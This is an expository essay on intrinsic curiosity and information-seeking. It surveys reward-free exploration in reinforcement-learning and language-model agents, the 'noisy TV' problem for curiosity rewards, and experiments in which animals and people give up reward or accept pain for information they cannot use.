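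*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Touati and colleagues pretrained such agents on data from exploratory algorithms in simulated control tasks. On unseen tasks, these agents did about 80% as well as agents trained fully on each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a single policy that controls a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and can pursue new rewards, reach new goal positions or imitate new movements without retraining. However, its training included some reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that the designers add to steer behaviour. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) argues that exploration alone is unlikely to produce useful data for a humanoid, which has many joints and balances poorly. It therefore adds recorded behaviour to the training.

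Some of this work ties exploration directly to later tasks. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that sends the agent where it is least certain about the values it would need for future rewards. In several settings, the agent then learns from less data than with other exploration methods. In other work, the agent has to find out the task for itself. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that identifies an unseen reward within a handful of episodes, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) uses the pretrained model to generate the exploration needed to identify the reward.

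None of these agents is guaranteed to perform well on every reward function. They can't optimize a reward that their features can't express. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even when the features can roughly express the reward, regression may select a poor policy, because it keeps the overall error across states small but may get the few high-reward states wrong.

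Language-model agents can also explore before receiving a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put several of them into three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps, with no task except to find out as much as they could. The researchers had listed things worth discovering, such as locations, objects and possible actions, and measured what share of these each agent found. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with the explorer's findings in its prompt.

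| Explorer | Share of the list found | Change in the fixed model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Poor exploration made results worse, evidently because the model could not ignore unhelpful notes as an ideal chooser could have. Training on tasks alone also made Qwen3-4B explore less widely. When Ye and colleagues instead trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, only to discover things on the list, its own success rate on tasks rose from 24.9% to 39.0%. That reward isn't intrinsic in the strict sense, since it depends on the researchers' list, but it rewards only exploration, not task completion.

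### Curiosity as a tool

In all these cases, exploration without a task reward is useful because of tasks that come later. The clearest case is the explorer of Ménard and colleagues, which gives every action in every state a score:

W_h(s, a) = min( H, 15H²β/n + (1 + 1/H) × average over next states s′ of the highest W_{h+1}(s′, a′) )

Here n is how often the agent has tried action a in state s at step h, and β is a confidence term that grows slowly with n. The agent always takes the action with the highest score. Actions it has rarely tried score high, and so do actions that lead to states with rarely tried actions. The formula contains no reward function. By the definitions used so far, this is an intrinsic reward for novelty, and the agent is curiosity-only during exploration.

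But Ménard and colleagues derived the formula entirely from the needs of later planning. They prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward is at most 3e√W + W, where W is the highest score at the starting state and e is about 2.718. Exploration stops when this bound falls to ε/2, where ε is the shortfall permitted in later planning. Plenty of novelty remains at that point, but the agent doesn't need more of it to plan within ε.

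Exploration can be wholly instrumental even when there is no task reward. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake and an agent preparing for unknown tasks will both explore an environment that gives no task reward, so exploring it isn't evidence for one motive over the other. Removing the task reward rules out a habit learned from earlier task rewards, but the agent may still be exploring because the information could be useful later.

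One might reply that only the designers have the future use in mind. Ménard and colleagues' explorer has no representation of a later task. It computes W and picks the action with the highest score, and it would do the same if its designers never gave it a task.

But even if the agent doesn't share its designers' purpose, that doesn't mean it values knowledge. At any given moment, Jin and colleagues' explorer is rewarded for something like being in state 17 at step 4. Pursuing that goal produces information, but the goal itself is neither information nor a later task.

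The reply is strongest for agents such as those in the 54-environment study, which had no planning phase and no later task. It is much weaker for language models, which can represent tasks that nobody has given them yet. In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) had agents study collections of files and software tools, then leave notes, indexes and scripts for a second agent that would face unknown tasks. Across four study methods and six benchmarks, the second agent did better with this preparation than with none in 21 of 24 comparisons. Raising the study budget from $1 to $50 led to sustained improvement on only one of the three benchmarks where the researchers tried it. In two of the six benchmarks, the files contained histories and examples that hinted at future tasks, and the studying agents often tried to anticipate the test, so they were plainly working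 towards tasks even though they had been given no task or task reward.

This makes it harder to design a test for intrinsic information-seeking. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, hardly any fact about a reachable state is irrelevant to decisions, because some reward function would make it matter. An agent that gives something up to learn such a fact may be preparing for a later task. To rule that out, an experimenter has to offer information that could not help with any later task, and the agent has to have learned, or been credibly told, that it won't help.

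## Tests with noise that cannot be learned

Static on a television screen is close to this kind of information. Each picture has no bearing on the next or on anything else in the room, so seeing it doesn't prepare an agent for any later task. An agent that watches static never sees the same picture twice and can never predict the next one. Schmidhuber used this example in 2010, as Pathak and colleagues note.

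Researchers have since put such screens into many training environments. These setups are reinforcement learning's closest equivalent to tests in which subjects must give something up to get information, because an agent that watches the screen loses time it could use to reach a goal or learn about the rest of its environment.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their games, so they built a test for it in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal. At each step it can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

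An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. When the researchers added a prediction-error reward, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still reached the goal consistently with enough training.

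Practice doesn't stop the agent from being drawn to the television, because even with a perfect model of it, the agent can't predict the next channel. If the reward is surprisal, the average reward per press is then the entropy of the channel distribution, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely channels, however often the agent has pressed the button.

The test differs from a true costed-information test because the agent receives another reward for the one it gives up. Someone who pays $1 for a useless look in the box loses money and gets nothing in return that the experimenter knows of. The agent in the maze gives up task reward but earns curiosity reward, and its training adds the two together. Suppose each channel change earns 0.01, the goal is 300 steps away, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less. Changing channels forever is then worth about 1 and heading for the goal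 about 0.05, so the agent's training favors staying at the television.

### A coin and a pattern

Suppose an agent can look at two screens. One shows the result of a new fair coin toss at every look, and the other always shows heads. The agent doesn't know this. For each screen, it starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of fresh tosses, a 25% chance that the screen always shows heads and a 25% chance that it always shows tails. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let p and p′ be the agent's probability of heads before and after it learns from a look. Three possible rewards are:

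Prediction error = (x − p)²

Information gain = sum over θ of P(θ | x) log₂[ P(θ | x) / P(θ) ]

Learning progress = (x − p)² − (x − p′)²

Here θ stands for the three possible rules behind a screen, so information gain measures how far a look changes the agent's beliefs about the rule. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it in the same way for the parameters of a neural network. The learning-progress reward goes back to Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward improvement instead of error. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the agent earns the following:

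| Look | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at either screen (heads) | 0.25 | 0.50 bits | 0.19 |
| Second look at the pattern (heads) | 0.06 | 0.08 bits | 0.03 |
| Second look at the coin (tails) | 0.56 | 1.00 bits | 0.31 |
| Hundredth look at the pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundredth look at the coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent has seen both heads and tails on one screen, it knows that this screen shows coin tosses, and it learns nothing more about the rule from further tosses. But each toss still produces a squared error of 0.25. Over a hundred looks, the agent earns about 25 in prediction-error reward from the coin and about 0.35 from the pattern.

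Before the first look, the agent's uncertainty about what it will see is 1 bit. Half of this comes from chance, which learning cannot remove, and half from not knowing the rule. Information gain measures only the second half, which is why *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as an appealing intrinsic reward. By the hundredth look at the coin, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from chance.

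An agent that seeks information or learning progress will also look at the coin at first. Its second look at the coin brings more reward than its second look at the pattern, because the agent learns something by finding out that the coin is random. A short visit to a noisy television is therefore weak evidence of what an agent is seeking. The motives lead to different behaviour only once the agent has had time to recognise that the noise is random.

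The reward an agent gets from noise also depends on what the information is about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world, and not about its rules, earns ln 6 nats (about 2.6 bits) from every throw of a fair die, because each result is a new fact. Someone who buys early news of a lottery result wants the same sort of fact, so being fascinated by random outcomes doesn't necessarily mean being confused about what can be learned.

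### Noise the agent can switch on

The inverse-dynamics features of Pathak and colleagues can leave out static on a television that runs by itself, or the movement of leaves in a breeze, because neither helps the network predict the agent's last action.

A remote control changes this, because a jump from a weather map to a football match now probably means that the agent has just pressed the button. To detect the jump, the network has to represent the pictures well enough to tell one channel from another. The forward model then has to predict these features, but it can't predict which channel will come up, even when its input includes the button press. Pathak and colleagues meant the features to keep information about whatever the agent controls, which includes a television with a remote control.

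Hou and colleagues tested how much noise harms exploration in MountainCar, a simulated driving task. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. They measured exploration by dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many the agent visited during training.

| Intrinsic reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
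|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Hou and colleagues' learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The learning-progress agent's exploration fell the least when noise was added, though it explored less than several other agents without noise. Its lead over the disagreement agent in the noisy version is uncertain because each agent was run only five times and the learning-progress agent's results varied widely.

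### Rewards that fade on noise

Hou and colleagues compute learning progress by training a second network to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the predicted earlier error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise, the two errors settle at the same level, so the reward averages zero. In a maze with 2,176 reachable states and no task reward, their agent visited more states than any other method tested when one wall showed static (1,434 states) and when the do-nothing action displayed a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, another method visited slightly more.

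Using the expected earlier error avoids a problem with the simplest version of learning progress, which compares the model's error on the same observation before and after one update. Suppose a model always moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. Its squared error on that observation then falls by 19%, even if the observation was a coin toss. The measured progress is a fixed share of the prediction error, so the agent will seek noise as much as before. The agent with the two screens avoided this because its prediction for the coin had stopped changing.

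Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed new random pixels at every visit. Their method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at each cell however long the model trains. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. The table shows each agent's final prediction error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

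| Intrinsic reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of its world. The one-step progress agent did much better, but worse than random movement. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and an agent moving at random soon reaches the learnable half.

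This experiment also offers a way to test curiosity-only agents by what they give up. They have no task reward to give up, but they can give up learning, and the prediction-error agent gave up nearly all of its learning for surprise.

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and reward the agent where they disagree. All of them eventually predict 0.5 for a coin toss, so they agree about it and the reward disappears. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) refined this reward in *CIG* by subtracting what earlier steps in the same planned sequence would already have taught the agent. They trained agents without task reward and counted completed tasks only as a measure of exploration. In three grid worlds with noise that the agent could trigger, their agent and a simpler disagreement agent kept completing tasks, while the other five methods' completions fell to almost none.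 In a button puzzle, however, noise had little effect, and one method explored more with noise than without, which Joseph and colleagues could not explain.

Other reports of robustness use weaker measures. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent still visited every cell of a large grid with a noisy region, but the agent could have done this and still lingered at the noise. Success rate is also a poor measure of lingering. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy room lowered one agent's success rate by about 8% and another's by about 11%, but the second agent, which had a random-network-distillation bonus, spent two to four times as long in the room as the first.

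### What an interest in noise rules out

In many video games, an agent that seeks surprise also scores points, so its score is weak evidence of whether its training rewarded surprise or points. A noisy television separates the two rewards because it is unpredictable but useless for the task. An agent rewarded only for the task gains nothing by watching it.

A slightly noisy observation can also be useful for the task, as when a blurry gauge gives a rough reading. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) considers such cases, with an agent choosing among options whose hidden values may change over time. It proves that the extra value an ideal reward-seeker places on exploring an option never rises as observations of that option become noisier. The reasoning resembles Blackwell's. An agent with clean observations could always add noise to them itself, so noisier observations can't let it do anything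 more. If an agent that chooses well explores an option more because observations of it have become noisier, task reward alone can't explain this.

The test is less good at identifying the agent's intrinsic reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display goes dark, or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows.

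They prove that an agent that maximises surprise will choose the display, and one that maximises information gain will find out about the alarm, provided that later rewards count for less or the agent has a finite horizon. The proof assumes that each agent follows the best policy for its reward, so poor training can't explain the choice. But an agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses the display if its horizon is long enough, and so does an agent rewarded for empowerment, because the buttons keep having an effect. Staying at a screen can therefore reflect an interest in surprise, novelty or control.

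Rewards for changes in belief don't always favour learning more, either. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while the three separate updates earn 1 each, or 3 in total. The agent then prefers to learn less, because it earns more reward by learning in separate updates.

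People are also drawn to noise. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants searching for rewards kept returning to a highly random region that contained none. They returned less when they had less hope of finding a better reward, but they still did so when there was no better reward to find. Novelty-seeking explained their choices better than surprise or information gain did. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) discuss whether behaviour like this is driven purely by information or is a rule of thumb for reaching goals. They think the distraction by noise points to a separate curiosity policy, but a rule of thumb that usually finds rewards could also mislead people in an unusual environment.

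### Whether the agent wants anything from the screen

An agent that keeps changing channels may be acting from a habit that surprise has reinforced, rather than seeking surprise at the moment it presses the button. This is possible in the agents of Burda and colleagues because the policy chooses actions without using the forward model. An experimenter could check by freezing the trained policy and fixing the television to one channel. An agent seeking surprise should stop pressing once it notices that the picture no longer changes, while one acting from habit should continue.

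Avoiding the noise doesn't show a desire for knowledge either. The critic in Bhaskara and Wang's system reduces the reward for noisy cells, and ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the agent visit them less. The agent would behave the same way if the same rewards came from a source that had nothing to do with learning.

A more informative test would add a learnable but useless pattern to the maze alongside the static, let the agent find out that neither helps it reach the goal, and then turn off the curiosity reward and freeze the policy. If the agent still delayed reaching the goal to study new patterns, left each one once it had learned it, and ignored the static, simple habit would be a poor explanation. Training might still have given the agent a more elaborate habit of looking at patterns until they become familiar.

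## Animals that choose information they cannot use

Experimenters can't read an animal's reward function in code, as they can an artificial agent's, so they have to infer what the animal wants from its choices. The costed-information test grew out of work that the psychologist L. Benjamin Wyckoff described in 1952. A pigeon pecked at a white key. In some periods pecking eventually brought food and in others it brought nothing, but the key looked the same in both. If the bird stepped on a pedal, the key turned red or green depending on the period. Stepping on the pedal never brought food, yet the pigeons kept doing it, and did it more when the colours matched the periods than when they were random. Psychologists call this kind of action an observing response.

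Wyckoff's colours still had one use, because they let a pigeon avoid pecking when no food was coming. In *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) describe the design that most researchers now use, which leaves the animal nothing to do after its choice. The animal picks one of two options, waits (for example, 10 seconds), and then receives food or nothing. If it picked the informative option, a cue at the start of the wait shows which outcome is coming, whereas the cues that follow the other option are unrelated to the outcome.

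People, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings tend to choose the informative option. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) used odours as the cues for mice in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*. In many of these experiments, the informative option yields less reward. Pigeons and starlings prefer it even when it yields a fifth as much food, for example when it brings food on 10% of choices and the alternative does so on 50%.

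### Early news of water

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested two rhesus monkeys, V and Z. A trial went as follows:

1. The monkey looks at a spot in the middle of a screen for 0.8 seconds.
2. Two coloured targets appear, one on each side, and the monkey picks one by moving its eyes to it.
3. A shape appears for 2.25 seconds. If the monkey picked the informative colour, a cross means a large reward and a wave pattern a small one. If it picked the other colour, the shape is random.
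4. The shape disappears and water flows. The small reward is 0.04 millilitres, and the large one is 0.88 for monkey V and 1.05 for monkey Z.

After a few days of training, monkey Z chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and monkey V nearly always.

The large and small rewards were equally likely whichever colour the monkey chose. The water went straight into its mouth, so it couldn't get more by licking at the right moment. Knowing the size in advance might have made the water more enjoyable, for instance by letting the monkey tense its cheeks and swish a large squirt around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which another cue, always informative, appeared for the last 1.5 seconds before the water. The monkey now had time to prepare whichever colour it chose, and choosing the informative one only let it learn the size about two seconds sooner. The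 monkeys preferred the informative colour about as strongly as before. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not just attached to a colour.

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later experiment with three targets. One always led to informative cues, one did so half the time, and one never did. Monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second and the second to the third.

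The animals in the 2009 experiment gave up nothing to get the information, however, so even a very slight attraction to one colour could have determined every choice. To measure how strong the attraction is, an experimenter has to make the animals give something up for the information.

### What monkeys give up

In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues tested whether monkeys would give up water for information they could not use. The monkeys chose between two gambles, with coloured columns on a screen showing how much water each could win. They learned the result of one gamble immediately and had to wait for the result of the other, but the water came no sooner in either case. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, monkeys took the informative gamble even when it offered up to 25% less water for the same chance of winning.

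The monkeys were also more curious when the stakes were higher. The result of an even gamble carries 1 bit of information whatever the size of the prize, so their curiosity depended on what the information was about, not just how much of it there was.

In 2019, Maya Zhe Wang and Hayden let monkeys choose between two gambles and then see what the rejected one would have given them. Seeing this did not affect the reward they were about to receive, but the monkeys gave up some of their drink to see it. They gave up more when the rejected gamble's result was more uncertain. For a gamble that either wins or gives nothing, uncertainty is highest at even odds, at 1 bit, and falls to 0.47 bits when the chance of winning is 90% or 10%. Ajuwon and colleagues report that monkeys' interest in advance news of their own rewards also grows with uncertainty.

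In another gambling task, however, capuchins and rhesus macaques looked at missed results no more often than chance would predict, while people's rate of looking differed from chance.

### When good news is itself rewarding

A monkey may choose the informative colour because it likes seeing the cross, even if it has no interest in information. The cross has often preceded a large drink, so it may have become attractive through conditioned reinforcement, also called secondary reinforcement.

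But the informative colour also leads to the wave pattern, which means a small drink. For monkey V, the cross predicts 0.88 millilitres and the wave pattern 0.04, which average 0.46, the same as the average after a random shape. An agent that learns only these averages should be indifferent between the colours, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka report that models using TD(λ), a popular learning algorithm, avoid early information.

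Conditioned reinforcement can explain the preference only if the cross attracts the monkey more than the wave pattern repels it. For example, if a cue's attraction grows with the square of the water it predicts, the informative cues have an average attraction of 0.39 and the random ones 0.21. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out such an imbalance.

Memory could produce a similar imbalance. Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interaction in 'observing behavior'*, trace observing responses to a small bias in working memory. The bias may be Pavlovian, meaning that a cue triggers it automatically, whether or not it helps the animal. On this account, good news keeps the animal engaged with the task, while bad news lets its attention lapse.

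A simplified calculation shows how such lapses could create a preference. Suppose wins and losses are equally likely, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the animal learns from every good-news cue but only half of the bad-news cues. Out of four informative choices, it learns on average from two wins and one loss, so the informative option seems to be worth 2/3. The random cues don't affect its attention, so the other option seems to be worth 1/2. Because three quarters of 2/3 is 1/2, the animal would accept winnings up to 25% lower to get the informative option, which happens to match the reduction in Blanchard and colleagues' experiment. The lapse rate is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that an animal could give up that much without getting any reward for information.

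The effect of even odds does little to show that animals want to reduce uncertainty, because both of the other explanations predict much the same pattern for news about the animal's own reward. The last two columns show how much more attractive the informative option is than the uninformative one, again with a win worth 1.

| Chance of winning | Uncertainty that the news removes | Extra attraction if cues count by the square | Extra attraction if half the bad news is lost |
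|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.09 | 0.05 |

All three quantities are largest in the 50% gamble. Comparing the 10% and 90% gambles would be more informative, because only an animal whose attention lapses after bad news should give up more reward for news about the 10% gamble than for news about the 90% gamble.

Brain recordings leave the same ambiguity. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The neurons tended to respond more to the informative target than to the other. The difference was larger in monkey V, which had the stronger preference, and in monkey Z it was larger on days when its preference was stronger. The researchers concluded that the same neurons signal the value of water and the value of information. But dopamine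 neurons also respond to anything an animal has learned to expect reward from, so they would respond to the informative target if an attractive cross or a lapse of attention had raised its learned value. Beierholm and Dayan offered their model as an alternative explanation of these recordings.

The alternative explanations fit other neurons less well. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a group in the monkey striatum, a region deep in the brain, that became active when the monkeys expected information, largely regardless of how much reward was at stake. This suggests that the brain tracks expected information separately from expected reward, although it doesn't show that these neurons cause the monkeys to choose information.

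### Bad news and punishment

An experimenter can distinguish a desire to know from a liking for good news by removing the cue that signals food. Suppose pressing a lever turns on a light if no food is coming and does nothing if food is coming. Pressing still removes all the uncertainty, because the absence of the light means food. An animal should therefore press if it wants to know, but it has no reason to press if it only wants to see a cue for food.

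Ajuwon and colleagues cite experiments from 1972 to 2010 in which pigeons did not seem motivated to reduce uncertainty when only the bad outcome had a clear signal. Yet pigeons give up some of the largest amounts of reward on record to get the informative option, so a large sacrifice is poor evidence that an animal wants to know. In pigeons, the size of the sacrifice probably reflects how attractive they find the cue for a good outcome.

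Unlike pigeons, rats in a 2023 experiment by Ajuwon and colleagues preferred the informative option even when no distinct cue announced food. One possible explanation is that the absence of a bad-news cue had itself become attractive, since after an informative choice it reliably meant that food was coming, although pigeons could have learned the same thing and apparently did not. Across species, good-news cues still influence choices more than bad-news cues do.

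Goldfish can learn by conditioning, yet in a 2024 experiment they showed no preference for advance information, which is a problem for explanations based on conditioned reinforcement. The experimenters took this as a sign that conditioning is not always enough to produce the preference, and that species with the preference may have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. A single negative result is limited support for these conclusions, and it might also reflect how well the task suited fish.

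In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016), monkeys could search for and look at cues that predicted their reward, although looking did not increase it. The researchers compared the monkeys' eye movements with simulated learning agents and concluded that the monkeys wanted both to reduce uncertainty and to see the positive cues. The effort of getting the information also mattered, and individual monkeys used different strategies.

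Punishments offer a further control, because a cue that precedes pain should become unpleasant rather than attractive. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite experiments from the 1970s in which rats preferred electric shocks that came with a warning. But once a rat knows the warning, its absence means safety, so the rat may be choosing long stretches of safety over constant uncertainty. The warning also lets the rat brace itself. An experimenter could remove that advantage by adding a second warning to both options just before the shock, as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka did with water.

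Tests that show a monkey the result of a gamble it rejected avoid more of these difficulties. A picture of what the rejected gamble would have delivered doesn't predict any water, so conditioning is less likely to make the picture attractive. The monkey may still like it because similar pictures have preceded water on other trials. It may also expect the result to help with later choices if it hasn't learned that each gamble is independent of the last.

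### Why the preference might pay in the wild

In 2015, the biologist Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that their starlings' choices, which lost the birds food in the laboratory, make sense in the wild. A wild bird that learns early that it will find no food can look elsewhere, but a bird in the experiment has to wait anyway.

Suppose a bird takes 1 second to find and try a patch of ground, and any food appears 10 seconds later. One kind of patch has food 10% of the time, and the bird can tell at once whether it does. The other kind has food 50% of the time, but the bird cannot tell in advance. The table gives the average time per meal.

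| Situation | Informative patches, 10% with food | Uninformative patches, 50% with food |
|---|---|---|
| The bird must sit through every wait | 110 seconds | 22 seconds |
| The bird can leave after bad news | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

In the first row, which resembles the laboratory, choosing the informative patches is five times worse than choosing the others. In the second row it is slightly better, because the bird makes ten quick visits and waits only once. Ajuwon and colleagues report that starlings, like monkeys, value information more when it comes earlier. This fits the foraging explanation, since a forager that gets bad news earlier can skip more of the wait.

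Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that seeking early cues should also help an animal learn, because it learns faster which actions lead to reward if a cue reveals the result soon after it acts. In their experiment, the monkeys' choice of target did not affect the amount of water they received, so early cues could not help them learn how to get more.

These explanations concern why animals have the preference, not what motivates an individual animal's choice. Natural selection could have produced a desire to know, a liking for good-news cues, or a habit of ignoring time spent waiting after bad news, and all three would often lead a wild bird to the informative patches. The pigeons showed no interest in a cue that signals only bad news, which counts against a desire to know in pigeons. In the wild, bad news is what saves time, so a bird with a general desire for useful information should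 seek it out.

An animal might also have learned from experience that early news is useful, and kept seeking it in the laboratory. That preference should weaken as the animal discovers that the news never helps there. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys kept choosing the informative colour in the original task, although they had an average of more than 150 chances a day to choose between the colours, and so ample opportunity to learn that they couldn't use the news. An inherited preference could persist however often the news proved useless.

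## People who pay for information they cannot use

Experimenters can tell people at the start that a cue is useless, check that they understand, and charge them money to see it. A monkey has to learn from experience that the cue is useless. Testing people therefore removes some of the ambiguity of the animal experiments, though people have several reasons for wanting information they cannot use.

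### Five cards and a price

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted the animal task for staff and students at the University of Melbourne. One round went as follows:

1. A lottery offers an even chance of 20 cents or nothing. The computer has already settled the result.
2. The participant chooses between two sets of five face-down cards. In the informative set, a majority of black cards means a win and a majority of red cards means a loss. In the other set, the colours have nothing to do with the result.
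3. The cards turn over one at a time, 3 seconds apart, and then the participant sees the result. The wait is 18 seconds for either set.
4. The informative set costs 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and the computer deducts this only if the participant wins.

The price came only out of winnings, so participants who lost the lottery paid nothing for looking. At the highest price, a buyer who won received 15 cents instead of 20, which lowered the lottery's average value from 10 cents to 7.5. The researchers told participants that their choice of cards could not affect the result.

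The 40 participants in the main experiment chose the informative set in 43.95% of rounds and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. Someone who always chose it would have given up 11.25%, and someone who cared only about money would have given up nothing. Participants chose it steadily less often as its price rose. It was free in a quarter of the rounds, but even if everyone had chosen it in all of those, they would have had to pay for it in about a quarter of the other rounds to reach 43.95%.

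Participants won A$9.10 on average, so the typical sacrifice was only about 27 cents in an hour. The share of informative choices did not change significantly over 112 rounds, which suggests that people were not just checking at the start whether the cards were useful.

The researchers also guarded against the lapses of attention that could explain the monkeys' preference. In about a tenth of rounds, one card showed a white X, and participants lost a dollar if they failed to press a key within 1.5 seconds. They responded in time to about 97% of the Xs, with no significant difference between the two sets. This means they did not ignore the uninformative cards, though they might still have found the informative ones more engaging.

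### A penalty for not knowing or a bonus for finding out

Bennett and colleagues explained the purchases with a model in which people dislike remaining uncertain over time. It fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than a model in which information has no value of its own. But this comparison doesn't show that they disliked uncertainty, because a liking for information would predict the same choices. Suppose a person's uncertainty is H before a look and H′ after it, and k measures how much they care. The two versions of the model give the look these values:

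Penalty for remaining uncertainty = −kH′

Bonus for information gained = k(H − H′) = −kH′ + kH

The bonus is larger by kH, but the person starts with the same uncertainty whichever cards they choose, so kH can't affect the choice. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone may not distinguish the two motives, and suggest looking for differences in brain activity.

Uncertainty is also not always unpleasant. *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior* (2026), a systematic review, cites evidence that uncertainty can prolong the pleasure of winning an unknown prize. It describes two kinds of curiosity: an interest in learning something, and a need to escape not knowing, which is linked to intolerance of uncertainty. Some buyers may therefore want relief from not knowing, while others may enjoy finding out.

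*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers an explanation that gives no value to information itself. People enjoy looking forward to a reward, and they enjoy it more if the news that it is coming was a surprise. In the model, the pleasure of anticipation has a weight of

η = η₀ + c × |surprise|

where η₀ is its ordinary weight and c is the size of the boost. Suppose a reward of 1 has probability p, an empty result brings neither pleasure nor dread, and S is the total pleasure of anticipation during the wait, before weighting. Good news arrives with probability p and is a surprise of 1 − p. Advance news is therefore worth an extra c × p(1 − p) × S. With even odds this is 0.25cS, and with odds of 10% or 90% it is 0.09cS. Like the explanations for animals, this one makes news most attractive when the uncertainty is greatest.

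S grows with the length of the wait, at least until people start to discount a distant reward heavily. The savouring experiment confirmed that people want advance news more when they have to wait longer for the reward. A desire for bits of information can't explain this, because news of an even gamble's outcome carries 1 bit however long the wait is. A dislike of uncertainty can explain it, since people who wait longer without news stay uncertain for longer.

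Bennett and colleagues also tested 40 new participants with cards that turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the whole wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. People bought information slightly more often when the cards turned over faster, even though the shorter wait gave them less uncertainty to avoid and less time to enjoy good news. The researchers suggest that people may discount information that arrives later, as they do money.

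### Heat for the result of a coin toss

A few cents may be too low a price to reveal much. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) used pain instead in *When knowledge hurts*, a study of 40 people. In each round, participants saw the two amounts they could win on a coin flip, but not which colour stood for which amount. To find out, they had to accept a burst of heat on the forearm, adjusted to feel mildly, moderately or highly painful to that person. The highest level averaged 45.8°C. Participants who refused saw the coin land but never learned how much they had won. The computer added the winnings to their total in either case.

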